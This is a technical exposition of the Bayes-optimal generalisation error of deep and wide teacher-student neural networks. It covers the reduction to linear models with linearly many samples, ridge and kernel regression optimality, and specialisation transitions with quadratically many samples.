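For inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates and weights of unit variance, the recursion starts at r₁ = 1. For each layer, let z be a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance r_l, and compute

r_{l+1} = E[σ(z)²],

κ₁⁽ˡ⁾ = E[zσ(z)] / r_l,

(κ*⁽ˡ⁾)² = r_{l+1} − r_l (κ₁⁽ˡ⁾)².

The number r_l is the variance of the weighted sums that enter layer l (it is unrelated to the conjugate parameter r of the replica calculation). The coefficient κ₁⁽ˡ⁾ is the slope of the straight line that best fits the activation over inputs of that variance, and (κ*⁽ˡ⁾)² is the variance of the activation that the line doesn't capture. In the first layer, κ₁ is the Hermite coefficient μ₁, and κ*² combines the contributions of μ₂, μ₃ and higher coefficients. The coefficients must be recomputed for later layers because their inputs have a different variance.

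As far as means and covariances go, each layer then behaves like a noisy linear layer:

σ(h) → κ₁⁽ˡ⁾ h + κ*⁽ˡ⁾ ζ,

where ζ stands for independent standard Gaussian noise in every neuron. In the real teacher this second part is a fixed function of the input and contains no randomness at all. It acts as noise because the student cannot predict it from a number of samples proportional to d.

Composing the layers gives a model with no hidden layer. Define

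ρ = ∏_l (κ₁⁽ˡ⁾)² and ν = Σ_l (κ*⁽ˡ⁾)² ∏_{m>l} (κ₁⁽ᵐ⁾)².

ρ is the variance of the teacher's linear part and ν that of everything else, so K_d = ρ + ν. According to Cui and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal error for the deep teacher equals the error for labels of the form

y = √ρ · wᵀx/√d + √(ν + Δ) · ξ,

where w has d independent standard Gaussian entries and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The widths have dropped out. As long as every width is proportional to d, a teacher with γ₁ = 0.5 and one with γ₁ = 5 are equally hard to learn. (Width does matter in theories of kernel renormalisation, which describe Bayesian students for a given data set rather than this average over matched teachers.)

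The formulas require an activation whose average is zero at every layer. Cui and colleagues assume odd activations, which always satisfy this, and note that ReLU minus a constant also works for one hidden layer.

They also tested the conjectured covariances on random networks with d = 500, estimating them from 100,000 inputs at the fourth and seventh layers. For tanh, sign and erf activations, the squared difference between the measured and predicted matrices was 0.4% to 0.8% of the squared size of the measured one. In networks with three and nine hidden layers, the distribution of the output approached a Gaussian as d rose from 10 to about 1,000. These tests support the recursion, but because the weights were drawn at random, they do not test whether students drawn from the posterior avoid specialisation.

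### The error for regression

The equivalent model is the linear regression problem of the previous section with signal variance ρ in place of 1 and noise variance ν + Δ in place of Δ. Write ε_y = ε + Δ for the error on noisy labels. The replica-symmetric equation becomes

ε_y = ν + Δ + ρε_y / (ε_y + α₁ρ).

The last term is the part of the linear function that the student has yet to learn. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation with one positive root:

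ε_y = ½ [ ν + Δ + (1 − α₁)ρ + √( (ν + Δ + (1 − α₁)ρ)² + 4α₁ρ(ν + Δ) ) ].

Without data, the error is ε = ρ + ν = K_d. For large α₁, ε ≈ ν + (ν + Δ)/α₁, so the error levels off at ν. More samples improve the estimate of the linear part but do not reduce the non-linear remainder while n stays proportional to d.

Cui and colleagues also allow correlated input coordinates. If the input covariance matrix has eigenvalues z with average one and distribution μ(z), the last term becomes the average of ρzε_y/(ε_y + α₁ρz) over μ. Directions in which the inputs vary more are easier to learn. The original paper's main formula for the overlap has an extra factor of ½ compared with the equations here. The factor is absent from the paper's derivation for one hidden layer, and it cannot be right, because even unlimited data would then leave half of the linear part unlearned.

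### Two layers of erf neurons

The error function erf(z) is an S-shaped activation much like tanh, and its averages have simple closed forms. For z of variance r,

E[erf(z)²] = (2/π) arcsin(2r/(1 + 2r)) and κ₁² = (4/π)/(1 + 2r).

Take a teacher with two hidden layers of erf neurons and unit weight variances. The recursion gives

| Layer | Input variance r_l | Slope squared κ₁² | Missed variance κ*² | Output variance r_{l+1} |
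|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.424 | 0.0401 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.465 | 0.660 | 0.0133 | 0.320 |

The linear part has variance ρ = 0.424 × 0.660 = 0.280, which is 87.6% of the output variance of 0.320. The remainder is ν = 0.0401 × 0.660 + 0.0133 = 0.0398, and about two thirds of it comes from the first layer. The teacher's linear share falls modestly with depth, from 91.4% with one erf layer to 85.2% with three.

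Inserting ρ and ν into the formula for ε_y and subtracting Δ gives the following errors:

| α₁ = n/d | ε with Δ = 0 | ε with Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.238 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.0715 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.0523 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.0441 | 0.054 |
| limit of large α₁ | 0.0398 | 0.0398 |

Two samples per input coordinate remove more than three quarters of the initial error of 0.320. When the labels have no noise, going from four to ten samples per coordinate reduces the error by only another 0.008.

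### Ridge regression attains the optimum

In the equivalent model, the weights are Gaussian and the labels depend on them linearly. The posterior mean is then the solution of ridge regression, which fits a linear function by minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ/√d)² + λ‖w‖².

The penalty λ keeps the weights small, and its best value is the ratio of noise to signal,

λ* = (ν + Δ)/ρ.

Cui and colleagues showed that ridge regression with this penalty, trained on the deep teacher's labels, attains the Bayes-optimal error. A student given the architecture and the exact prior, and able to average over the whole posterior, therefore predicts no better than ridge regression.

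For the erf teacher with Δ = 0, the optimal penalty λ* is 0.142. It is positive even though the labels contain no noise, because the non-linear part of the teacher acts like noise in the linear fit. Ordinary least squares (λ = 0) has an error of 0.080 at α₁ = 2, compared with the optimal 0.0715. As α₁ falls towards 1, the least-squares error grows without bound, while the optimal error at α₁ = 1 is 0.127.

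Kernel regression, which trains only the readouts of an infinitely wide layer of random neurons, can reach the same optimum. When n is proportional to d, the matrix of kernel values between training inputs is effectively

κ₁² XXᵀ/d + κ*² I,

where the rows of X are the inputs and both coefficients now belong to the kernel's own activation. The second term acts as a built-in ridge penalty. The best explicit penalty is therefore

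λ*_kernel = κ₁² (ν + Δ)/ρ − κ*².

If the teacher has one hidden layer and the kernel uses the same activation, this is Δ. If the kernel's activation is much less linear than the teacher, the built-in penalty is too strong and the best explicit penalty is negative. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the teacher has one tanh(2z) layer, the kernel is built from sign neurons, and λ*_kernel ≈ −0.24. The total penalty is still positive because κ*² is 0.363 for the sign function, so the problem still has a unique solution.

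Random-feature regression, which trains only the readouts of a layer of random neurons, stayed above the optimal error when the layer was finite, even with the best penalty. The teacher is effectively linear in the original coordinates, but a finite random layer distorts them. Cui and colleagues show that the method amounts to Bayesian inference with the wrong prior. The distortion disappears only when the layer becomes infinitely wide compared with the input.

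### Classification

Suppose now that the student sees only the sign of the teacher's noisy output. The same reduction applies, with the sign taken at the end. The student's estimate of the linear part and the teacher's noisy output are two Gaussian numbers with correlation √(ρq/(ρ + ν + Δ)), where q is the overlap between the true linear weights and those of a posterior sample, scaled so that q = 1 means perfect knowledge. Two such numbers have different signs with probability

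ε_class = (1/π) arccos √( ρq/(ρ + ν + Δ) ).

The single-layer theory gives q = r/(1 + r), with the conjugate parameter

r = (2α₁ρ/V) · E[ φ(aξ)²/Φ(aξ) ], V = ρ(1 − q) + ν + Δ, a = √(ρq/V).

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and ξ is a standard Gaussian random variable. For the erf teacher with Δ = 0 and α₁ = 2, the solution is q ≈ 0.645, and the student misclassifies about 23% of new inputs. With real-valued labels, it would reach q = 0.887. Even if the student knew the linear part perfectly, it would still misclassify 11.5% of new inputs.

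Logistic regression and ridge classification, which fit a linear function to the signs, come very close to the optimum but do not reach it. For a teacher with two hidden layers of tanh(2z) neurons, Cui and colleagues calculated that the error rate is about 0.0001 above the optimum for logistic regression and 0.001 above it for ridge classification. Sign labels make the posterior over the linear weights non-Gaussian, so its mean is no longer the solution of a ridge problem.

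### The proof

In 2023 Camilli, Tieplova and Jean Barbier proved the reduction to a linear model for one hidden layer. The 2025 theorem of Camilli and colleagues covers any fixed number of layers and has a better rate of convergence. It compares the mutual information between the teacher and the data, I_L for a teacher with L hidden layers, with the corresponding quantity I_{L−1} after removing the last hidden layer. To compensate for the missing layer, the shorter teacher's output acquires a factor κ₁⁽ᴸ⁾ and additional Gaussian noise of variance (κ*⁽ᴸ⁾)². If d_m is the smallest of the input dimension and the widths, then

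|I_L − I_{L−1}| / n ≤ C · (1 + √(n/d_m) + n/d_m) / √d_m.

Both information terms also include information about the added noise, which a separate formula removes. Applying the step L times leaves a model without hidden layers, whose information and error were already known rigorously. The accumulated ρ and ν match those Cui and colleagues had conjectured, and the difference between the Bayes-optimal errors of the deep and linear models tends to zero.

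The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The activation is odd and twice differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives. Tanh and erf qualify, but ReLU and the sign function do not.
- The function that turns the network's output into a label meets the same requirements. The identity, used in regression, does.
- All weights and readouts are independent standard Gaussians, and so are the input coordinates.
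- The labels contain Gaussian noise with Δ > 0.

The Δ = 0.1 column for the erf teacher is therefore a proven limit, but the Δ = 0 column and the classification formula still depend on the conjectures.

For n = 2d_m, the factor multiplying C is about 0.2 at d_m = 500 and 0.02 at d_m = 50,000. The theorem doesn't specify C, so these values show how quickly the two models approach each other but give no guarantee for a network of a given size. The bound also tends to zero beyond the linear-sample regime, as long as n grows more slowly than d_m^{3/2}, which is one million samples at d_m = 10,000. As α₁ grows without limit within this range, the student learns the linear part perfectly and its error remains at ν.

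The theorem compares two separate learning problems, in which each student learns from its own teacher, so it does not by itself imply that a linear student does well on the deep teacher's data. To reach that conclusion, Cui and colleagues applied an existing theorem about regression with Gaussian features to the equivalent model. They call this step heuristic, but cite work from the same year that justified it in some settings.

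### Removing one layer at a time

As in the single-layer proof, a continuous path connects the two problems. Let h be the vector of outputs of layer L − 1. For t between 0 and 1, the teacher's output is

S_t = √(1 − t) · vᵀσ(W⁽ᴸ⁾h/√k_{L−1})/√k_L + √t · κ₁⁽ᴸ⁾ uᵀh/√k_{L−1} + √t · κ*⁽ᴸ⁾ ζ,

where u is a new vector of Gaussian readouts and ζ is fresh noise for every sample. At t = 0 this is the network with L hidden layers, and at t = 1 it is the shorter one with noise. If the free entropy barely changes along the path, the two ends must nearly agree.

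The derivative with respect to t has one group of terms from the student and another from the teacher. The student's terms vanish exactly by the Nishimori identity. In the teacher's terms, the linear part of the old layer cancels against the new linear readout because they have the same covariance. This leaves a comparison between the non-linear part of the old layer and the noise ζ.

For a single sample, the noise and the non-linear part have the same variance up to small fluctuations, because of how κ₁ and κ* are chosen. Pairs of samples are harder to handle because the noise is independent across samples, whereas the non-linear parts all come from the same weights and are therefore correlated. There are about n² pairs, so even weak correlations could add up to a large total. Camilli and colleagues control these correlations by using the near-orthogonality of random inputs, whose normalised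 inner product is about 1/√d, and the fact that hidden layers preserve it. The leading correlations then cancel, leaving a remainder that decays faster.

The proof also uses the fact that the variance of the free entropy ln Z(D)/n across teachers and data sets is at most a constant times 1/n + 1/d_m. This bound is hard to prove for a deep network because changing one early weight affects every later layer. The proof does not assume Gaussian outputs or the absence of specialisation, so for smooth activations the regression formula no longer depends on those conjectures.

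### Simulations

The most direct test of the formula is to sample the posterior. Cui and colleagues did this for one hidden layer with d = k = 1,000, or about a million weights. They used ReLU shifted to have zero mean, for which there is an efficient Gibbs sampler (an algorithm that repeatedly redraws some of the variables while holding the others fixed). They let the sampler settle for 15,000 steps, averaged over the next 15,000, and repeated the experiment for 20 teachers. The errors agreed well with the formula. The 2025 theorem does not cover the shifted ReLU, which is not odd, so the agreement is useful evidence that the result extends further.

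In other experiments, the teachers had one or two hidden layers of 700 tanh(2z) neurons, with d = 500 and noiseless labels. For one hidden layer, ρ = 0.532 and ν = 0.103, so the predicted error at α₁ = 2 is 0.18. Over 30 trials, ridge and kernel regression with the best penalties followed the predicted curves. Cui and colleagues also used gradient descent to train all layers of networks of width 1,500, about twice the teacher's width. These networks never beat the predicted optimum, as the theory requires, although testing one training procedure cannot establish a lower bound on the error.

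When n is of order d², a network can learn more than a linear function. Cui and colleagues studied this regime only numerically, because the conjecture of Gaussian outputs needs corrections there. Their teachers had d = 30 and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, or 620 weights in all, with either ReLU or erf(2z) activations. A network of width 30, trained with the Adam optimiser for 2,000 passes through the data, reached errors of about 0.00001. For the erf(2z) teacher, the best linear function has an error of 0.131, about ten thousand times larger.

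Kernel regression did better than ridge regression on the ReLU teacher because with this many samples it can also learn the quadratic part. Its error was still roughly a thousand times that of the trained network, which fits the error of 0.011 that remains for ReLU once a student knows the linear and quadratic parts. The trained network must therefore have learned higher-order terms. At d = 30, however, 900 samples correspond to both α = 1 and α₁ = 30. The runs show that the linear plateau ends, but they are too small to determine at which α it ends.

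## Quadratically many samples with one hidden layer

When n = αd², the student has enough data to learn more than a linear function. Barbier and colleagues use a number R₂ and a function Q(v) to describe what it learns. R₂ measures how well the student has learned the quadratic part of the teacher, and Q(v) measures how closely student neurons with readout v match their counterparts in the teacher. If all readouts are equal, Q(v) is also a single number, so two numbers replace the 10,000 neuron overlaps of a network with k = 100.

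The derivation assumes the student knows the readouts, which does not change the result in the limit. If each of 100 readouts takes one of four values, together they hold at most 100 × ln 4 ≈ 139 nats of information. With 20,000 samples, that is 0.007 nats per sample, which shrinks like 1/d as the network grows.

### The covariance as a power series

Take two networks a and b, which may be the teacher and a posterior sample or two posterior samples, and feed both the same Gaussian input. Neuron i of network a and neuron j of network b receive weighted sums with correlation

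Ω_ij = (1/d) W_iᵃ · W_jᵇ.

For two standard Gaussian numbers y and z with correlation c, Mehler's formula gives E[σ(y)σ(z)] = Σ_ℓ μ_ℓ² c^ℓ/ℓ!. Summing over all pairs of neurons gives the covariance of the two outputs:

K = Σ_{ℓ≥1} (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) R_ℓ, with R_ℓ = (1/k) Σ_ij v_i v_j Ω_ij^ℓ.

The sum starts at ℓ = 1 because a non-zero μ₀ only shifts every output by an amount the student already knows.

Most of the infinitely many overlaps R_ℓ simplify because unrelated neurons overlap only by chance, with Ω_ij about 1/√d. There are about k² such pairs, so together they can contribute at most about k/d^(ℓ/2) to R_ℓ. At d = 200 and k = 100, this bound is about 7 for ℓ = 1, 0.5 for ℓ = 2, 0.035 for ℓ = 3 and 0.0025 for ℓ = 4. As the network grows, the bound for ℓ = 2 stays at γ, while those for ℓ ≥ 3 vanish.

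**The linear part.** R₁ is the overlap between the two networks' vectors Wᵀv/√k, which have d entries each. With n of order d², there are about αd samples per entry, so the student learns the vector perfectly and R₁ = 1. At finite size, a small error remains, which the formula of the previous section estimates. For tanh(2z) with d = 200, α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, there are α₁ = 100 samples per input coordinate, and the unlearned linear part adds about (0.103 + 0.1)/100 = 0.002 to the error.

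**The quadratic part.** R₂ compares two symmetric d × d matrices:

R₂ = (1/d²) Tr(SᵃSᵇ), with S = Wᵀ diag(v) W/√k.

With n = αd² samples, the student can learn S partly but not completely. As with the linear part, it can do so without matching any single neuron. R₂ therefore cannot be expressed in terms of matched neurons and has to be a separate order parameter.

R₂ ranges from γv̄² without data to 1 + γv̄² with perfect knowledge, where v̄ is the mean readout. The offset γv̄² comes from the length of the input. When readouts share a sign, an unusually long input raises all the quadratic contributions together, and the student can predict this effect without any labels.

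**All higher parts.** For ℓ ≥ 3, only large overlaps matter. Barbier and colleagues assume that each student neuron can have a large overlap with at most one teacher neuron. The order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary, so one may number the student's neurons to put these large overlaps on the diagonal. Neurons with the same readout are interchangeable, so their diagonal overlaps should all tend to one value:

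Q(v) = the average of Ω_ii over the neurons i with readout v.

Every higher overlap is then a moment of this profile, R_ℓ = E_v[v²Q(v)^ℓ]. For continuous readouts, one sorts the values of v into a finite number of bins, lets d grow, and only then makes the bins narrower. The number of neurons in each bin therefore grows with d, which avoids having as many order parameters as weights.

Collecting the higher terms in g(q) = Σ_{ℓ≥3} μ_ℓ² q^ℓ/ℓ! gives

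K = μ₁² + (μ₂²/2) R₂ + E_v[v² g(Q(v))],

K_d = μ₁² + (μ₂²/2)(1 + γv̄²) + g(1),

and the Bayes-optimal error

ε = K_d − K = (μ₂²/2)(1 + γv̄² − R₂) + g(1) − E_v[v² g(Q(v))].

Because the lowest-order term in g is cubic, modest overlaps reduce the non-linear error very little. With tanh(2z) and equal readouts, an overlap of Q = 0.5 removes only about 8% of the non-linear error of 0.103.

### Denoising a matrix

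The energy term of the replica calculation depends on the covariance K and has the same form as in a single-layer problem once the outputs are assumed to be jointly Gaussian. The entropy term, which counts the weight matrices with given values of R₂ and Q(v), is harder. Fixing Q(v) involves products of two weights and leads to independent one-weight problems, but fixing R₂ involves products of four, and Barbier and colleagues found no direct way to do the integral. They instead treat S as the unknown, which leads to a matrix denoising problem.

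Suppose someone hides the matrix S/√d and shows us

Y = √x · S/√d + Z,

where Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with entries of variance 1/d (2/d on the diagonal). A larger x means a clearer view. How well can we estimate the hidden matrix?

For large d, the eigenvalues of S/√d hardly vary from one draw to the next. If d = 200, k = 100 and all readouts are 1, for example, 100 eigenvalues are zero and the others follow a fixed curve. With Gaussian weights, all orientations of the matrix are equally likely beforehand. The unknown is therefore how the matrix is oriented, and the normalising constant of the posterior involves an average over all rotations O:

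∫ dO exp{ (d/2) Tr[O A Oᵀ B] }.

Here A has the eigenvalues of the hidden matrix (times √x) and B is the observation. The exponent is large when O turns A into line with B. This average is the spherical integral, or HCIZ integral, after Harish-Chandra, Itzykson and Zuber. It is rarely possible to evaluate it for large general matrices, but here B is a noisy version of A, and the answer depends only on ρ_Y, the density of the eigenvalues of Y. The smallest achievable mean square error, per row of the matrix, is

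mmse_S(x) = (1/x) [ 1 − (4π²/3) ∫ ρ_Y(y)³ dy ].

The information that Y carries about S, divided by d², follows by integration:

ι(x) = ¼ ∫₀ˣ mmse_S(t) dt.

If the layer is wide (large γ) and the readouts average to zero, the eigenvalues of Y follow a semicircle distribution with variance 1 + x. The integral of ρ_Y³ is then 3/[4π²(1 + x)], so mmse_S(x) = 1/(1 + x) and ι(x) = ¼ ln(1 + x). A matrix with independent Gaussian entries gives the same values. The error is lower at smaller γ because the eigenvalues have extra structure that helps separate signal from noise.

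### Replacing the distribution of the quadratic matrix

In the network, S depends on the neurons' weights, so if student neurons align with teacher neurons, the student's and teacher's quadratic matrices must become similar too. Computing the entropy term therefore requires the joint distribution of the replicas' matrices S⁰, S¹, …, Sˢ for a given profile Q(v), and this distribution is intractable.

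Barbier and colleagues replace it with a simpler one. They start from independent matrices, each built from Gaussian weights, and multiply their joint density by

exp{ ½ τ Σ_{a<b} Tr(SᵃSᵇ) }.

A positive τ favours replicas with similar matrices. They choose τ so that the average of Tr(SᵃSᵇ)/d² agrees with the true distribution. The true value is easy to find from the neuron overlaps. The diagonal pairs contribute E_v[v²Q(v)²]. Each off-diagonal Ω_ij² averages 1/d, and together these contribute γv̄². Matching the two distributions gives

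mmse_S(τ) = 1 − E_v[v²Q(v)²].

Among all joint distributions with this moment, the tilted one is closest in relative entropy to the distribution of independent matrices. It does not reproduce every property of the true distribution, so the replacement may not be exact when μ₂ ≠ 0.

The parameter τ is the signal strength at which a noisy observation of S gives as much information about S as knowing the neurons to accuracy Q(v). In the wide-layer example with equal-strength readouts, 1/(1 + τ) = 1 − Q², so τ is zero at Q = 0, 0.33 at Q = 0.5 and 4.3 at Q = 0.9, and it grows without bound as Q approaches 1.

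The weights do not have to be Gaussian, even though the spherical integral requires a matrix with no preferred orientation. For weights of ±1, the substitute distribution still uses Gaussian weights, and the actual prior enters separately through the entropy of Q(v).

### The free entropy

Combining the energy and entropy terms gives the replica-symmetric free entropy for Gaussian label noise:

f = −½ ln[2πe(Δ + K_d − K)]
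 + (γ/α) E_v[ ψ(Q̂(v)) − ½ Q(v)Q̂(v) ]
 + (1/4α)(1 + γv̄² − R₂) R̂₂
 + (1/α)[ ι(τ) − ι(τ + R̂₂) ].

R̂₂ and Q̂(v) are the conjugate parameters, and the terms have the following meanings:

- The logarithm is the energy term, as in linear regression, and rewards any reduction of the error K_d − K.
- The terms with Q̂(v) are the entropic cost of aligning individual neurons. The function ψ is the one-weight free entropy of the single-layer theory, here at signal strength Q̂(v). The factor γ/α is the number of inner weights per sample.
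- The terms with R̂₂ and ι are the cost of knowing S better than the aligned neurons already imply. The data raise the effective signal strength for S from τ to τ + R̂₂, and the difference in ι is the information gained.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the saddle-point equations:

R̂₂ = αμ₂²/(Δ + ε),

R₂ = 1 + γv̄² − mmse_S(τ + R̂₂),

Q̂(v) = (α/γ) v² g′(Q(v))/(Δ + ε) + [R₂ − γv̄² − E_v(v²Q²)]/(2γP_v(v)) · ∂τ/∂Q(v),

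Q(v) = E[w⁰⟨w⟩].

In the last equation, w⁰ is a single weight drawn from the prior and ⟨w⟩ is its best estimate at signal strength Q̂(v). For Gaussian weights, the equation becomes Q = Q̂/(1 + Q̂). P_v(v) is the fraction of neurons with readout v. As before, the solution with the largest f gives the Bayes-optimal error.

### The universal solution

For weight distributions that are symmetric about zero, the equations always have a solution with Q(v) = 0 for every v. The student then learns the linear part, some of S and nothing else. The higher parts of the teacher act as label noise of variance g(1), which leaves

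R₂ = 1 + γv̄² − mmse_S(R̂₂), R̂₂ = αμ₂²/(Δ + ε).

This solution does not depend on the weight distribution, provided it has mean zero and variance one, because the eigenvalues of S are the same for binary and Gaussian weights in the limit. Barbier and colleagues therefore call the solution universal. It is a form of feature learning, since the student tunes combinations of its weights to the task, although no student neuron resembles a teacher neuron.

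For ReLU with a wide layer and mean-zero readouts, we can solve the equations by hand. Write e for the quadratic part of the error, which starts at c = μ₂²/2 = 0.0796 without data. Substituting mmse_S(x) = 1/(1 + x) gives

e² + [Δ + g(1) + (2α − 1)c] e − c[Δ + g(1)] = 0.

This is the equation for linear regression with signal variance c, noise variance Δ + g(1) and 2α in place of α₁. The factor of two appears because S has d²/2 unknowns. With Δ = 0.1 and g(1) = 0.0113, the solutions are

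| α = n/d² | R₂ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| limit of large α | 1 | 0.011 |

At any finite γ, the universal error is no higher than in this table, because 1/(1 + x) is an upper bound on mmse_S(x).

If μ₂ = 0, there is no quadratic part to learn, so the universal error does not depend on α. For tanh(2z) it stays at 0.103, the level at which the linear-sample theory ends.

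### The specialised solution and the transition

A specialised solution has Q(v) > 0 for at least some readouts. Barbier and colleagues find one numerically by starting the iteration with overlaps close to 1, which corresponds to a student that begins near the teacher. Starting from zero overlaps gives the universal solution. They define the specialisation transition α_sp as the value of α up to which the best solution has Q(v) = 0 for all v.

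The activation erf(2z) makes a good example because its g has a closed form:

g(q) = (2/π)[ arcsin(8q/9) − 8q/9 ], with g(1) = 0.131.

Take Gaussian weights, equal readouts v = 1, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1. Since μ₂ = 0, the terms with R₂ disappear and a single equation remains:

Q/(1 − Q) = (α/γ) · g′(Q)/(Δ + g(1) − g(Q)).

The free entropy, up to a constant, is

f(Q) = −½ ln[Δ + g(1) − g(Q)] + (γ/2α)[Q + ln(1 − Q)].

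The solution Q = 0 exists for every α and has error 0.131. A stable specialised solution first appears at α ≈ 1.48:

| α | Q | ε if specialised | Solution with the higher f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | 0.73 | 0.095 | universal |
| 1.61 | 0.86 | 0.065 | equal |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.029 | specialised |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.012 | specialised |

For α between 1.48 and 1.61, a student that starts near the teacher can stay in a state with an error below the Bayes-optimal one. This does not contradict optimality, because nobody can find that state from the data alone. At α_sp ≈ 1.61 the two free entropies are equal, and the Bayes-optimal error drops from 0.131 to 0.065.

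The universal solution still exists above the transition. Near Q = 0, g′(Q) is proportional to Q², so the right-hand side of the equation is much smaller than the left and the iteration returns to zero. This holds at every α when μ₂ = 0. At α = 2 and d = 200, the specialised solution has about e^3400 times the posterior probability of the universal one, but an algorithm that starts without information can remain in the metastable universal state.

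### How the readouts change the transition

The readout appears in the equation for Q̂(v) as v², multiplied by the amount of data. A neuron with a stronger readout affects the labels more, so the student can recover it from fewer samples.

For erf(2z) in the same setting, consider a teacher in which no other neuron has specialised yet. A single neuron with readout v then becomes worth recovering once

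α > 1.83/v².

For v = 2 the threshold is 0.46, and for v = 1 it is 1.83. With equal readouts, the transition comes at 1.61 instead of 1.83 because the neurons specialise together. Each recovered neuron removes some of the effective noise that hides the others.

When the readout weights have a few distinct strengths, groups of neurons specialise in turn. Barbier and colleagues use an example in which v is ±3/√5 or ±1/√5 with equal probability, so the stronger half of the neurons produces 90% of the teacher's non-linear variance. For erf(2z), the equations predict that this half specialises at α ≈ 0.91, where the error falls from 0.131 to 0.075. The weaker half follows at α ≈ 4.65, where the error falls from about 0.020 to 0.015. For the similar activation tanh(2z), they also find a second transition, near α = 5, with little effect on the error.

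Gaussian readouts vary continuously in strength, and the transitions form an infinite sequence from the strongest neurons to the weakest. The error curve is the envelope of all the partially specialised solutions. Barbier and colleagues note that with Gaussian readouts the solution with the lowest error always has the highest free entropy, whereas with discrete readouts these can be different solutions. This suggests that learning is easier with Gaussian readouts, but it does not prove that an algorithm can do it quickly.

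For ReLU with γ = 0.5 and very little label noise (Δ = 0.0001), Barbier and colleagues report these transition points:

| Readouts | α_sp |
|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | 0.22 |
| +1 or −1 with equal probability | 0.12 |
| Gaussian | 0.02 |

The difference between 0.22 and 0.12 must come from the quadratic matrix, since the readouts have the same strength in both cases and the rest of the free entropy depends only on v². The Gaussian value needs some caution because Gaussian readouts can be arbitrarily large, so a few neurons should pass the threshold at any α above zero. In the erf(2z) example at α = 0.1, only neurons with |v| above 4.3 pass it. These make up about two in 100,000 neurons, so a network with 100 neurons would almost never contain one.

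### Purely quadratic activations

If σ(z) = z² − 1, all Hermite coefficients except μ₂ vanish and the network is linear in S:

F(x; θ) = (1/d) Tr[S(xxᵀ − I)].

Maillard and colleagues solved the Bayes-optimal problem for this activation with Gaussian weights in 2024. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* that the problem reduces to inferring a random matrix from linear measurements, so existing results for single-layer models and matrix denoising apply.

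With equal readouts and Gaussian weights, the student can never recover individual neurons. Suppose that two teacher neurons receive weighted sums a and b. They contribute a² + b² to the output (apart from constants), and so would two neurons receiving (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, since

(a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2 = a² + b².

More generally, any rotation of the rows of W leaves WᵀW unchanged. A Gaussian prior gives the rotated weights the same probability, so no amount of data can distinguish the original neurons from the rotated ones. The correct solution therefore has Q = 0 at every α. For γ below about 1, Barbier and colleagues' numerical solution of the general equations seems to have Q > 0 instead, with a free entropy within about 1% of the correct one. Adding a cubic term to the activation breaks the symmetry, because a³ + b³ changes under the same rotation.

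A discrete prior also breaks the rotational symmetry. If every weight is +1 or −1, most rotations produce weights that the prior excludes. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) predicts a specialisation transition for quadratic activations with discrete weights.

Even without specialisation, a student can predict a quadratic teacher perfectly. Maillard and colleagues found that, without label noise, a student with Gaussian weights recovers S exactly once α exceeds a threshold. Counting free parameters suggests where to expect this threshold. For k < d, the matrix WᵀW has kd − k(k − 1)/2 of them, or (γ − γ²/2)d² in the limit. At γ = 0.5 this gives α = 0.375, whereas counting all the weights would give 0.5. The difference comes from rotations of W, which no data can determine. This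 perfect-recovery threshold differs from α_sp, which concerns W itself.

*How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rewriting outside the Bayes-optimal setting, to networks with equal readouts trained to minimise the training error plus a penalty on large weights. The width then limits the rank of S, and the weight penalty becomes a penalty on the trace of S, the sum of its eigenvalues. A narrow layer can therefore regularise the student by restricting it to the teacher's strongest directions.

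### Two earlier versions of the theory

Barbier and colleagues reached the free entropy above in stages during 2025. Their January paper, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition*, uses one scalar overlap for all neurons, so it cannot represent neurons with different readouts specialising at different α. It also has two separate free entropies, one for each phase, and places the transition where the specialised one overtakes the universal one. The universal formula contains the matrix-denoising function ι. The specialised formula has a simpler term in its place,

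−(1/4α) ln[1 + R̂₂(1 − Q²)].

The final theory gives this term if ι(x) is set to ¼ ln(1 + x), its value for a matrix with independent Gaussian entries. After specialisation, the January version thus ignores that S is a product of weight matrices. In the final paper, Barbier and colleagues extend the older formula to a full profile Q(v) and compare it with simulations for ReLU. The extended formula tends to place the transition at too large an α, and it predicts the overlaps less accurately than the new theory. For activations with μ₂ = 0, S does not contribute and the two theories agree.

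The May paper, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks*, already has the profile Q(v), the tilted distribution and a single free entropy for both phases. Its formula for one hidden layer is the same as the final paper's, but Barbier and colleagues present it there as a tractable approximation. In the final paper, they conjecture that the formula is exact when μ₂ = 0 and extend the method to deeper networks.

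## What the equations assume and what is proved

The derivation of the equations for quadratically many samples has several unproved steps. Nguyen and Barbier derive similar equations by a different method for μ₂ = 0. They call their argument heuristic and note that the few rigorous results for Bayesian networks this wide are all in simpler settings. Some of the steps are much more doubtful than others. The equations may well be exact in the limit with one hidden layer and an odd activation such as tanh, but with a purely quadratic activation they appear to contradict a proven result.

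### Gaussian outputs

Barbier and colleagues consider the outputs of the teacher and a fixed number of posterior samples on the same new input. They assume that, as d grows, these outputs become jointly Gaussian with variance K_d and covariance K, and that neither number depends on the particular data set. The energy term then depends only on K_d and K, rather than on the whole joint distribution of the outputs.

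The relation ε = K_d − K holds even if the outputs are not Gaussian, because the error under square loss depends only on averages of products of two outputs. Non-Gaussian outputs could still make the predicted error wrong, since they would change the free entropy and therefore the overlaps that maximise it.

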